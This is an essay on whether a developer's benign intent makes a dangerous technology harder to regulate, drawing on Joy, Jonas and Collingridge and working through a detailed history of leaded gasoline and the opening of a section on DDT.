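# Does Benign Developer Intent Change the Governance of a Dangerous Technology?

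## What the question asks and how history can answer it

Governments restrain dangerous technologies by banning some products, licensing others, limiting how much of a substance a product may contain, and signing treaties against use in war. The makers of these technologies had different aims. German troops fired mustard gas from 1917 to injure enemy soldiers. Refiners sold leaded gasoline from 1923 to stop engines from knocking, but the lead in the exhaust also injured people. The historical question is whether a good aim makes a harmful product harder to restrain than a weapon. The effect of the aim is fairly hard to isolate, because a product meant to help people usually does help some of them, and they pay for it, come to rely on it, and object when someone proposes to take it away.

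Restraint means a binding limit on making, selling or using a technology, up to a full ban. A company's promise to be careful does not count, and neither does a government's advice.

The right remedy depends on which part of that story explains the difficulty. If officials go easy on a product because its makers mean well, a legislature could correct the error fairly easily by telling officials to apply the same safety test whatever the product is for. If officials go easy because millions of people have already bought the product, requiring the same test would change little, and the legislature would do better to act before the product goes on sale.

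### Four things that "intent" can mean

A person who calls a technology well intended may mean its stated purpose, which is what the developer, seller or state says it is for. The private motive behind that statement, such as profit, a promotion or sincere concern for the sick, is a different thing, and outsiders can rarely establish it. The benefit delivered is also separate, since a product may do less than its seller promised, or do something useful that nobody intended. So is what the maker knew about the harm, which has to be dated because it can change over time. A firm can start selling a product without knowing it is harmful, receive alarming toxicology results ten years later, and go on selling it for another twenty under the same stated purpose.

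Benign intent is the developer's aim of producing a benefit. A developer can have it while knowing about side effects or not caring about them. For example, a manufacturer who wants to raise farmers' yields, and knows that the product sickens field hands, has benign intent under this definition. A definition that required innocence would exclude every case in which the maker knew of the harm, and those cases show whether a good aim still protects a product when its maker cannot claim ignorance.

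Officials can respond only to what they can see. A regulator who treats a useful product gently is almost always reacting to its stated purpose or its benefit rather than to the developer's private motive. So if intent affects the people who write the rules, it must do so mostly through what the developer says. Private motive could still affect how hard a firm looks for harm and what it does with the results.

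Stated purpose carries most weight where a technology is dual use, meaning usable for both peaceful and hostile ends. The mathematician John von Neumann thought most technology was like this. In a 1955 article that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes at length, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years. If he was right, a lawmaker who wants the benefit without the weapon often cannot just ban a list of objects, and needs a purpose-based rule, which permits or forbids the same thing according to its intended use. Such a rule may let a factory keep a drum of a chemical for killing insects but make it a crime for a neighbour to keep the same chemical for killing people. Inspectors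 then have to judge plans and paperwork as well as the chemicals themselves.

### Joy, Jonas and Collingridge

Joy (2000), a computer scientist who had co-founded Sun Microsystems, brought the contrast between weapons and products to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Government laboratories developed the weapons, which were largely military. Corporations were doing nearly all the development of the newer technologies, which had clear commercial uses and could make a great deal of money.

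Joy saw several difficulties in this. Warnings about the new technologies had existed for years without reaching the public, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". The danger would also build up through a series of small advances, each sensible on its own, so no single step would look like the one to refuse. And it would be hard to verify that anyone had given a technology up, because forbidden work would look much like legitimate work. He thought verification had been simpler in 1945, because nuclear technology divided reasonably well into commercial and military parts, and instruments could measure the radioactivity from bomb tests. Inspectors of commercial genetics or nanotechnology would have to look inside private firms, which would resist to protect their trade secrets.

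He did think restraint was possible. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy. Because this precedent concerns a weapon, it is better evidence for the contrast he drew than for his hope of restraint.

The developers' good aims contribute little to Joy's argument, which is odd for an argument about intent. His reasons are money, disclosure and the difficulty of inspection. All of these would apply to a weapon with a large civilian market, and almost none to a benevolent invention that nobody wanted to buy. His account of the atomic bomb also weakens any simple contrast between military and commercial technology, since he describes physicists continuing after Germany's surrender, probably from momentum, with no market to serve.

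The philosopher Hans Jonas had earlier approached the question through ethics. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) described older moral systems in which only consequences close to the act counted. "No one was held responsible for the unintended later effects" of a well-meant, well-performed act, and he thought this fair because human power had a short reach and called for little foresight. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and cannot be undone, so in his view ignorance no longer excuses the agent. He recognized that the resulting duty to know the consequences is hard to meet, because the knowledge needed to predict them lags behind the knowledge that lets people act.

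Jonas returned to the theme in a 1982 essay, *Technology as a Subject for Ethics*. Lopes (2025), in *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas*, quotes its central claim that technology has a threatening side both when people use it malevolently, for bad ends, and when they use it benevolently, for its most proper and legitimate ends. The danger lies more in success than in failure, because an invention that fails stays small, whereas Jonas held that every technological capacity, once in use, tends towards use on a larger scale. The German version of the essay, which Oliveira (2025) discusses in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, compares technical power to breathing, which people have to do, rather than to speech, which they can withhold. People apply each new possibility ever more widely until it becomes a permanent necessity of life.

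In the preface to a 1984 book, which Lopes also quotes, Jonas wrote that a sane fear can avert a sudden nuclear holocaust with relative ease, but that the slow, cumulative threats are much harder to counter. This is a philosopher's judgement, and confirming it would require a survey of how governments have handled both kinds of danger. His view of nuclear war looks optimistic, given the arsenals that still exist.

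The French philosopher Gérard Lebrun classed Jonas among the technophobes. Oliveira (2022), in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia*, replies that Jonas asked for voluntary brakes and a serious examination of consequences, never for an end to technology. Oliveira adds that Jonas expected few people to listen, because the blessings of immediate success would drown out any appeal for modesty. That is close to a prediction about politics, but it is based on the effects of success, so it would apply equally to a product whose maker cared only about money.

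In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma about timing. Early on, legislators could easily limit a technology, but they have no evidence about its effects to justify a limit. By the time they have that evidence, the technology is hard to control because companies have built factories and trained workers, engineers have designed other products around it, and users have formed habits. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can still reverse easily if they discover harmful effects.

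Only half of this Collingridge dilemma applies to weapons, because their designers specify the harm in advance and nobody has to wait for evidence of it. Collingridge's account therefore predicts that civil products will be restrained later than weapons, even if no official considers the developers' intent.

### How intent might weaken restraint, and what else might

Intent could still have its own effect, most obviously through the burden of proof, the rule deciding whether a maker must show safety or a critic must show harm. Officials may presume that a product meant to help is safe until someone shows otherwise. Where the harm is slow and statistical, this presumption can settle the matter for decades, since neither side can prove its case and whoever carries the burden loses. If this happens, hearing records ought to show officials asking for less evidence of safety from the maker of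 a useful product than they would for an equally toxic one without the good purpose. Even then, the officials may be responding to the product's benefit rather than its maker's intent, since a real benefit is worth some risk.

Legal categories could have the same result even if nobody felt any goodwill. Statutes sort products by purpose, into categories such as weapons, medicines, pesticides and fuels, and each category has its own agency and default rules. A product placed in a permissive category starts under lenient rules and may stay under them long after the facts have changed, because reclassifying it often takes new legislation.

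An attractive purpose can also earn a firm trust. People tend to believe those who seem to share their goals, so officials may accept the firm's assurances and invite its scientists to help write the standards. Talk of responsibility can have a similar effect. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes the opening speech at Microsoft's 2018 developer conference, in which the chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited Jonas's 1973 essay on technology that outstrips our ability to control it. Nadella then named privacy, cybersecurity and ethical artificial intelligence as the pillars of the company's plans. The speech may have been entirely sincere, but listeners had no way to tell, and those it reassured had less reason to ask for a binding limit.

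Finally, developers may excuse themselves. Joy's account of his own thinking offers an example. He knew that weapons researchers faced moral dilemmas but did not expect to face any in computing, or at least not so soon. In the 1980s he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, and it left him calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its lengthy section on dangers. One man's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests how developers might excuse themselves without being dishonest, because someone who thinks of the job as helping people does not look for those it could harm.

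The same essay also supports the opposite view. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work if he came to believe it made the world less safe. A developer who wants to help people has a reason to quit that a cynical one lacks, so benign intent might sometimes lead to earlier restraint.

Other explanations do not depend on intent. One is the strength of a technology's constituency, the people and firms who gain from it and will defend it politically. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) observes that biotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, has "enormous societal support". But armies, contractors and the towns around their plants defend weapons too, so a strong constituency and a benign purpose do not always go together, which makes their effects easier to distinguish. Another explanation is the availability of a substitute, a different product or method that supplies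 most of the same benefit. Where one exists, users lose little from a ban, and the firm that makes the substitute may even lobby for the ban.

The number of producers matters because a government can bargain with and inspect five firms far more easily than five thousand. Here too biotechnology differs from nuclear weapons, because it needs no heavy industry, as *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* points out, and many more people may soon be able to use it. The remaining explanation is how visible the harm is and how long it takes to appear. Gas casualties fill a field hospital within about a day and everyone knows the cause, whereas a slow poison adds some cases to a disease that people were already getting, and finding them takes statistical analysis.

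These explanations are hard to separate from intent because a good aim often creates the conditions they describe. The developer sets out to make something useful, the useful thing finds buyers, and the buyers fight the ban. Intent is a cause in the broad sense that there would have been no buyers without the developer's aim, but not in the narrower sense, since officials who gave way to the buyers would have done so even if the developer had had bad intentions. People who claim that "good intentions make regulation harder" usually don't say which sense they mean, and the evidence for one can be strong while the evidence for the other is weak.

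The ideal test of the narrower claim would compare two products that had the same users, profits, substitutes and harms and differed only in their makers' stated purpose. No historical case fully meets that standard. The closest are those in which chemists developed similar molecules for opposite purposes, or a government proposed using the same explosive for war and for digging canals. Changes within a single case also help. A product's stated purpose often stays the same for decades while other conditions change, and if a ban comes soon after a cheap substitute becomes available, the stated purpose was probably not what had delayed the ban.

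### The warning lag

Historians can at least measure delay. The warning lag is the number of years from the first documented expert warning of serious harm to either the first binding limit or a near-total ban, so any quoted lag needs to specify the endpoint. In a hypothetical case, a physician warns in 1950 that a solvent damages the liver, a government caps its use in factories in 1962, and a near-total ban follows in 1990. The lag is 12 years to the first limit and 40 to the ban. If an archivist then finds a 1931 letter in which a factory doctor gives the same warning, the lags become 31 and 59 years, although the history of the solvent's regulation is unchanged.

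The start date also depends on who counts as an expert and what counts as a serious warning. People looking back pick out the warnings that proved right. Journals of the day also carried warnings that came to nothing, and officials had no sure way to tell the two apart, so a long lag does not by itself prove negligence.

The start date means something different for weapons, because the design itself serves as the warning and no time is spent discovering the harm. With a civil product, scientists usually spend years working out whether the harm is real, and then people who accept that it is real spend more years fighting over what to do. Only the second period can be fairly compared with the lag for a weapon. Separating the two periods requires another date, the one by which most specialists agreed that the harm was real, and historians can dispute that date too.

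End dates can be just as misleading. The first limit may be weak, such as a cap set above the level anyone was using. A ban may exempt the largest uses, or apply in one country while exports continue. Products that no government has yet restrained have no end date, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

The choice of cases may be the largest source of bias. People remember a harmful product because the harm was large and the response late. A product that a regulator stopped in its second year hurt few people, and no historian wrote about it. With weapons, people may well be more likely to remember the treaties that worked than the many arms that were never restricted. Comparing famous product disasters with famous weapons bans would therefore make benign technologies look harder to restrain than weapons, even if there were no difference.

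Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on the governance of artificial intelligence, addresses the gap in the record in *Paths Untaken* (2022), which examines technologies that states, firms or scientists delayed, abandoned or never built, although they seemed feasible and attractive. Maas argues that such restraint is more common than people think, partly because technologies that were never built leave little evidence for them to notice. His cases help balance any list of disasters, but they also need careful interpretation, because a technology may go unbuilt when it would not have worked or nobody wanted to pay for it. To count a case as restraint, a historian needs evidence that someone wanted to build the technology and someone else stopped them.

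## Leaded gasoline

Tetraethyl lead is a poisonous liquid that a German chemist first made in 1854. It had no commercial use until December 1921, when researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a small dose in gasoline stopped engines from knocking. American drivers could buy leaded fuel from 1923, and from about 1930 to 1976 it made up roughly nine-tenths of the country's gasoline. Its stated purpose, better engines and less wasted oil, hardly changed in that time, while the evidence of harm, the law and the car makers' interests did. The case therefore gives some idea of which of these three had delayed limits on its use.

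### Knock and the choice of lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon, but part of it may then explode at the wrong moment instead of burning smoothly. This is called knock, and it makes a metallic rattle, wastes power and can wreck the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock. The low-octane gasoline of the 1910s kept engineers from building the high-compression engines they wanted. Tetraethyl lead raises the octane rating. In the hot cylinder it breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause knock and then leave through the exhaust pipe.

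Charles Kettering, who ran GM's research, had a personal reason to solve engine knock, because critics blamed it on the electric starting system he had invented. In 1916 he hired Thomas Midgley, a mechanical engineer with no training in chemistry, to work on the problem. Midgley's team tried iodine, which damaged engines, and aniline, which smelled so bad that Midgley's wife made him sleep in the basement, according to Martel's sympathetic biography, *Thomas Midgley, Jr*. They also tried ethanol, an alcohol, and it worked well. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car fueled by gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol to an engineers' meeting. He told the audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", according to *The Secret History of Lead* (Kitman, 2000), a much more hostile account.

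Two months later the team found lead, which had real advantages. Treating a gallon of gasoline took two to four grams of the lead compound, costing about a cent, whereas alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel to do the same job. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company archives, gives these figures and reports Midgley's March 1923 forecast that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. That forecast implies a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year. Blending even 10 percent alcohol into all of it would have taken 600 million gallons of alcohol a year, when Prohibition had recently outlawed alcoholic drinks.

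Cost probably mattered less than supply. The Ford Motor Company told a government adviser in 1925 that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a 10 percent blend would have cost one or two cents per gallon of fuel and replaced some of the gasoline. Ford favoured alcohol, and the price might have risen at such volumes, but the difference in cost was not obviously large.

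The bigger difference was that GM could protect its profits from tetraethyl lead by patenting its use in fuel, which it did even though the compound itself was old. Midgley had applied for a patent on one alcohol blend in 1920, but nobody could own the general idea of blending alcohol into fuel. Any distiller could make alcohol, and even Martel, who admires Midgley, notes that competitors could have entered that market and taken GM's sales. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation, whose name left out the word "lead", to sell the additive. The chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it.

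### Midgley and Kettering

Martel portrays Kettering and Midgley as well-meaning engineers. Geologists were predicting an oil shortage, and high-compression engines would stretch the supply. A 1936 DuPont history found by Kovarik supports this account. It says that an "important special motive" for the research was GM's wish to get high-compression engines on the road before the oil ran out, because they could switch to alcohol more easily. Lead was meant to be a temporary step toward a better fuel. When two men died making the additive in Dayton in 1924, Midgley was despondent and considered quitting, until Kettering told him that such deaths were an unavoidable part of progress.

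Kitman writes that the same men knew about the hazard and the alternatives but chose the profit. The evidence that they knew of a hazard is strong. In 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned them directly, as did Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

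In October of that year another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the United States Public Health Service of a serious menace to public health, predicting that lead oxide dust would hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*). When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but that nobody had collected experimental data. GM and DuPont were nevertheless confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

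Within weeks, Midgley had lead poisoning himself. Early in 1923 he complained of "lead-lined lungs" and took six weeks' rest in Florida. From there he wrote to an oil executive that poisoning from handling the pure fluid was almost impossible, because it stung the skin. He also worked out how much money the additive could make. In October 1924, after five workers had died at a refinery, he poured the fluid over his hands in front of reporters and sniffed it for a minute. Martel wonders whether it was the diluted product, but a newspaper account that Rosner and Markowitz quote called it pure.

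The illness shows that Midgley knew the concentrated fluid could poison a person, but not that he expected exhaust to poison the public. Having recovered after a rest, he may have concluded that people got over lead poisoning. The letter to the Surgeon General is more damaging, because in it he admitted having no data and still gave assurances. Judged by either the illness or the letter, he had benign intent as defined earlier. Midgley later invented the CFC refrigerants, which also proved harmful, though the harm took decades to discover.

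### The deaths of 1924 and the 1925 conference

Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, ran for about two months. Workers breathed the vapour when they opened the reaction vessels between batches and squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In late October 1924 they began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five of the plant's 49 men died within days and another 35 fell seriously ill. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the House of the Butterflies because so many of them had snatched at imaginary insects. In May 1925 a labour campaigner put the total at 11 deaths, but the figures in Kovarik's introduction add up to at least 19.

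New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline after men died from making the additive, and New York's ban lasted more than three years. The additive's good purpose did not prevent the bans, even though none of these deaths came from breathing exhaust.

The companies answered with a United States Bureau of Mines study that had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. GM had paid for the study under contracts that became stricter over time. The first, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 the bureau had to submit its manuscripts to GM for comment, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided writing the word "lead" in their own letters, in case one leaked. The bureau released its reassuring results the day after the fifth Bayway victim died. Alice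 Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading experts on lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. More than a hundred people attended, and the companies spoke first. Kettering and Robert Kehoe, a physiologist working for the industry, stressed that the additive would save fuel. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation said motor fuels were essential to civilization, and called the discovery an "apparent gift of God" that the industry could not give up just because some animals had died in experiments. Midgley blamed the workers' deaths on their own carelessness.

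Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied poison gas and car exhaust, replied that lead poisoning would develop so gradually among the public that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. This is close to what happened. Hamilton pointed out that inspectors could control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country.

They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Henderson had written privately that in the past authorities banned a substance only after it had killed a number of people, and that in future the maker of such a substance should have to prove it harmless first. Most of the public health experts present did not go that far. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban.

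Lead's defenders also argued that it had no substitute. Midgley had told chemists in April that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although his own 1922 paper listed alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock. Kettering was more careful at the conference, conceding that alcohols and some other fuels prevented knock but saying they could not do so for the great volume of ordinary gasoline. That was arguable, given how much alcohol would have been needed. But a few months later Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, a form of benzene, were "equal or superior" to Standard's leaded gasoline at preventing knock. The organizers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but dropped the subject at the last minute and ended the conference after one day.

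At its close the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of medical scientists to investigate. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 people: 134 drivers, garage hands and filling-station attendants who worked with leaded fuel, 57 people who did similar work with unleaded fuel, and 61 who worked in factories with heavy lead dust. Some had changes in their red blood cells that can be a sign of lead, but the researchers saw no obvious poisoning. To judge the general public's exposure, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. The test had run for only 1,000 hours, and independent researchers found far more lead in city air when they finally measured it in the 1960s.

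In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that states enforced suitable regulations. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, which such a short study could not detect. It asked Congress to fund continued research under the Surgeon General, but Congress never did. The report led to leaded gasoline going back on sale.

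### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, took over the research. He also ran a laboratory named after Kettering at the University of Cincinnati. In 1928 he wrote that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public should pay for further studies. For the next four decades he and his colleagues did most of the research on lead in gasoline. He held that anyone who wanted to restrict the product first had to show that it did harm.

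This is a fairly ordinary demand for evidence on its own, but Kehoe made it very hard to satisfy by combining it with a theory of what counted as harm. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years. He set it for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, roughly the level at which a physician could detect symptoms, so a child whose only symptom was slower learning would never have counted as a case.

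Critics also had little chance of producing the evidence Kehoe asked for. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Industry representatives offered him research money, then threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work stopped. Kehoe may well have believed his own theory, but no independent laboratory had the funds to check it.

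### How the rule fell

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because it kept spoiling his samples. He was trying to calculate the age of the Earth from the lead that forms as uranium decays in meteorites, and lead was getting in from the air, the water and even his own hair. After learning to keep it out, he realized that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Patterson showed that the usual amount of lead in people, which Kehoe's theory had treated as natural, was mostly pollution.

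Kehoe, who reviewed Patterson's article before publication, advised the journal to print it so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing evidence to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later samples from polar ice and ocean sediment confirmed his findings. He had established how much lead people were exposed to, but not how many people it made ill.

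Car makers then gained a reason to want lead removed from gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90 percent cuts in three other exhaust pollutants. GM preferred to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, which pass exhaust over platinum surfaces, and lead ruins the platinum. GM had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it no longer lost money when lead sales fell. In January 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that lead-free gasoline be available for cars with converters. To justify the order, the EPA had to show only that lead damaged the converters and did not have to prove harm to people.

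Limiting lead to protect health took longer. The EPA issued those limits in November 1973, after a court had given it 30 days to decide. They reduced the average lead content of all gasoline in steps, from about two grams per gallon to half a gram. The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other firms sued. A three-judge panel struck down the limits in December 1974, but the full court restored them in March 1976 by a vote of five to four.

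The statute let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm, and that the harm had to come from gasoline lead alone. The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) rejected both points. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes damage, so the agency could act before harm occurred. Danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can be enough. And because lead has the same effect in the body whether it comes from exhaust, food or old paint, the agency could consider how much gasoline added to the total.

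This reading ended Kehoe's rule for fuel additives. The EPA still had to give reasons and evidence for finding a significant risk, so the burden of proof did not shift entirely to manufacturers. The change came mainly from the wording Congress chose in 1970. The House had passed a version requiring specific findings of fact, which would probably have preserved the old rule, but Congress adopted the Senate's looser version.

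Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied the evidence about children that Kehoe's threshold lacked. Blood shows mostly recent exposure, while teeth preserve a longer record, so from 1974 Needleman and his colleagues collected the shed milk teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as family background. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, which led to an inquiry, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted another in 1991. Both inquiries cleared Needleman, and researchers in other countries obtained similar results.

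In 1985, 40 percent of the gasoline Americans bought still contained lead. The EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by January 1986, and justified the order with a cost-benefit analysis. For 1986 the agency estimated the extra cost to refiners at about $600 million and the benefits at about $1.9 billion, in 1983 dollars. The benefits included less medical treatment and remedial schooling for children, but nearly half were savings on car maintenance, because lead corrodes spark plugs and exhaust systems. The agency estimated another $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in adults, but did not rely on that figure because the evidence was newer. These estimates suggest that leaded gasoline by then cost many motorists more in maintenance than it saved them on fuel.

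### The end of sales for cars, and the damage

The United States banned the last leaded fuel for road vehicles from January 1996, and most of Europe had done the same by 2000. Sellers had meanwhile turned to poorer countries, and Kitman reports that gasoline in some of them contained more lead per gallon than Western refiners had typically used. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, and its filling stations stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. Some replacements for lead also caused problems. American refiners adopted an additive called MTBE, which leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater, as McGarity (2019) describes in *MTBE*.

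The fall in children's blood lead levels is the simplest measure of leaded gasoline's effect. American children under six averaged 16.5 micrograms per decilitre when the phase-out began, and Kovarik gives an average of 3.6 by 1996. Less lead in paint and food cans explains part of the fall, but similar declines followed the end of leaded gasoline in many other countries.

Estimates of the total damage require more assumptions. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben combined national blood surveys with records of leaded gasoline use to reconstruct the childhood exposure of Americans alive in 2015. Using published estimates of lead's effect on IQ scores, they estimated a loss of 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. The surveys began in 1976, so they had to infer earlier exposure from the relationship between blood lead and gasoline use. Blood tests also detect lead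 from paint, so the estimate does not isolate the harm from gasoline.

In 2018, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues compared death rates among about 14,000 American adults with different levels of blood lead, measured years earlier, and attributed about 400,000 deaths a year in the United States to lead. That estimate covers lead from every source. People with more lead in their blood also tend to be poorer and to smoke more, and the researchers could only partly adjust for these differences. Neither study isolates the effect of gasoline, but gasoline was the source of about 90 percent of the lead in American air, so its share of the harm is likely to be large.

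### Aviation fuel in 2026

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline. About 175,000 of them fly in the United States, and they used some 180 million gallons in 2023, according to the *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. The FAA aims to end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, and by 2032 in Alaska.

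The agency's plan depends on the market choosing among three unleaded fuels, and the agency has not yet set detailed schedules for the nationwide change. It has concluded that no unleaded fuel can simply replace the leaded one. Each aircraft will need new paperwork and a new fuel label, and some will need engine work. Ryan (2026) reports in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* that no producer supports mixing its fuel with a rival's unleaded fuel, which could leave different regions selling incompatible products.

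Environmental groups and other critics think the agency is too patient. In Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), they point out that the EPA formally found in 2023 that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. They note that this finding obliges both agencies to set standards and that neither had proposed any. They also argue that approved unleaded fuels exist for nearly all the aircraft.

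The letter cites evidence that the exposure is real. One study of children near Michigan airports found that blood lead rose with piston-engine traffic and fell in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when there was less flying. Another estimated that the resulting IQ loss costs $1.06 billion a year nationwide in lifetime earnings.

A 2024 law bars airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 from restricting its sale until the end of 2030, unless a qualifying replacement becomes available there sooner. Offering pilots unleaded fuel has not been enough on its own to end leaded sales. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years although it also offered unleaded.

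### How long it took, and why

The table gives the warning lag in years from Clark's letter of October 1922. This is a reasonable starting point because the letter concerned street dust from leaded gasoline, not just factory dangers.

| Endpoint | Date | Full years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bans sales (later lifted) | October 1924 | 2 |
| EPA issues national limits to protect health | November 1973 | 51 |
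| Full appeals court upholds the limits | March 1976 | 53 |
| United States bans leaded fuel for road vehicles | January 1996 | 73 |
| Algeria ends the last sales for cars | July 2021 | 98 |
| Leaded aviation fuel | Still on sale in 2026 | 104 so far |

The first binding limit on leaded gasoline came after two years, and the first lasting national limit came after about half a century. Most of that time was spent establishing whether the exhaust was harmful. Once the EPA concluded that it was, it set limits immediately, and a court upheld them within three years.

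The additive's good purpose probably had the most influence at the beginning. In 1922, before the companies had paid for any research, a Public Health Service official advised against investigating the additive because a study might take a year and ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. This looks like a presumption of safety. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, made the reasoning explicit in a private letter in 1925. He agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, so even this letter does not show how much belief in progress, rather than money, influenced him.

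Lead was added to gasoline to stop engine knock, but alcohol and benzol also stopped it. An official who cared only about better engines had no reason to prefer lead. The companies preferred it because it was the additive they could patent and sell at a high margin. Their claim that nothing else worked helped them by making an objection to lead sound like an objection to the modern car.

For the four decades after 1926, the industry's control of research explains the governance of leaded gasoline better than its developers' purpose does. Officials could seldom weigh the fuel's benefits against its harms, because hardly anyone outside the industry was studying the harms. Some delay was likely in any case, since Patterson's methods for keeping stray lead out of samples did not exist in 1926 and subtle effects on children would have been hard to find. But a government laboratory could have measured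 lead in city air and followed up Byers's patients long before the 1960s.

The additive had the same purpose in 1975 as in 1925, but by 1975 GM was building cars that could not use it. Leaded aviation fuel suggests that the lack of a substitute can delay a ban even when no one is hiding the harm. The EPA has acknowledged the danger, and the only company supplying tetraethyl lead to the American market expects to stop making it eventually. Pilots still buy the fuel because many of their engines were designed for it, and replacing the fuel will cost them money.

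## DDT and the regulation of pesticides

DDT is an insecticide that armies, health services and farmers used in enormous quantities from the 1940s to the 1960s. Some of its early uses saved lives, and nothing else worked nearly as well for them, whereas lead was one of several additives that could stop engine knock. DDT is therefore a strong test of whether a good purpose protects a product from regulation. The United States ended almost all farm use of DDT at the end of 1972, about 27 years after government scientists first warned about it. Leaded gasoline took roughly twice as long to reach its first lasting national limit.

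### What DDT does, and why people valued it

A chemistry student first made DDT in 1874, but nobody found a use for it until 1939, when Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, discovered that it killed insects on contact. Nerve cells send signals by opening channels that let sodium in and then closing them. DDT holds an insect's channels open, so its nerves keep firing until the insect goes into spasms and dies. Dry DDT passes through human skin poorly, so health teams could blow the powder inside people's clothes without making them obviously ill.

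In the winter of 1943–44, typhus, a disease spread by lice, broke out in Naples. Allied teams dusted more than a million people, at first partly with older powders and then with DDT, and the epidemic was over by spring. Malaria campaigns used DDT because it lasts. It barely dissolves in water and breaks down slowly, so for six months or more after one spraying, a wall can kill the mosquitoes that rest on it. Sri Lanka had about a million malaria cases a year before spraying and 18 in 1963. Müller won the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1948 for his work on DDT.

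In 1970 the US National Academy of Sciences credited DDT with preventing 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. That can't be right, since it would mean DDT prevented about 25 million deaths a year from a disease that had probably been killing a few million. But even a twentieth of the Academy's total would be 25 million lives saved.

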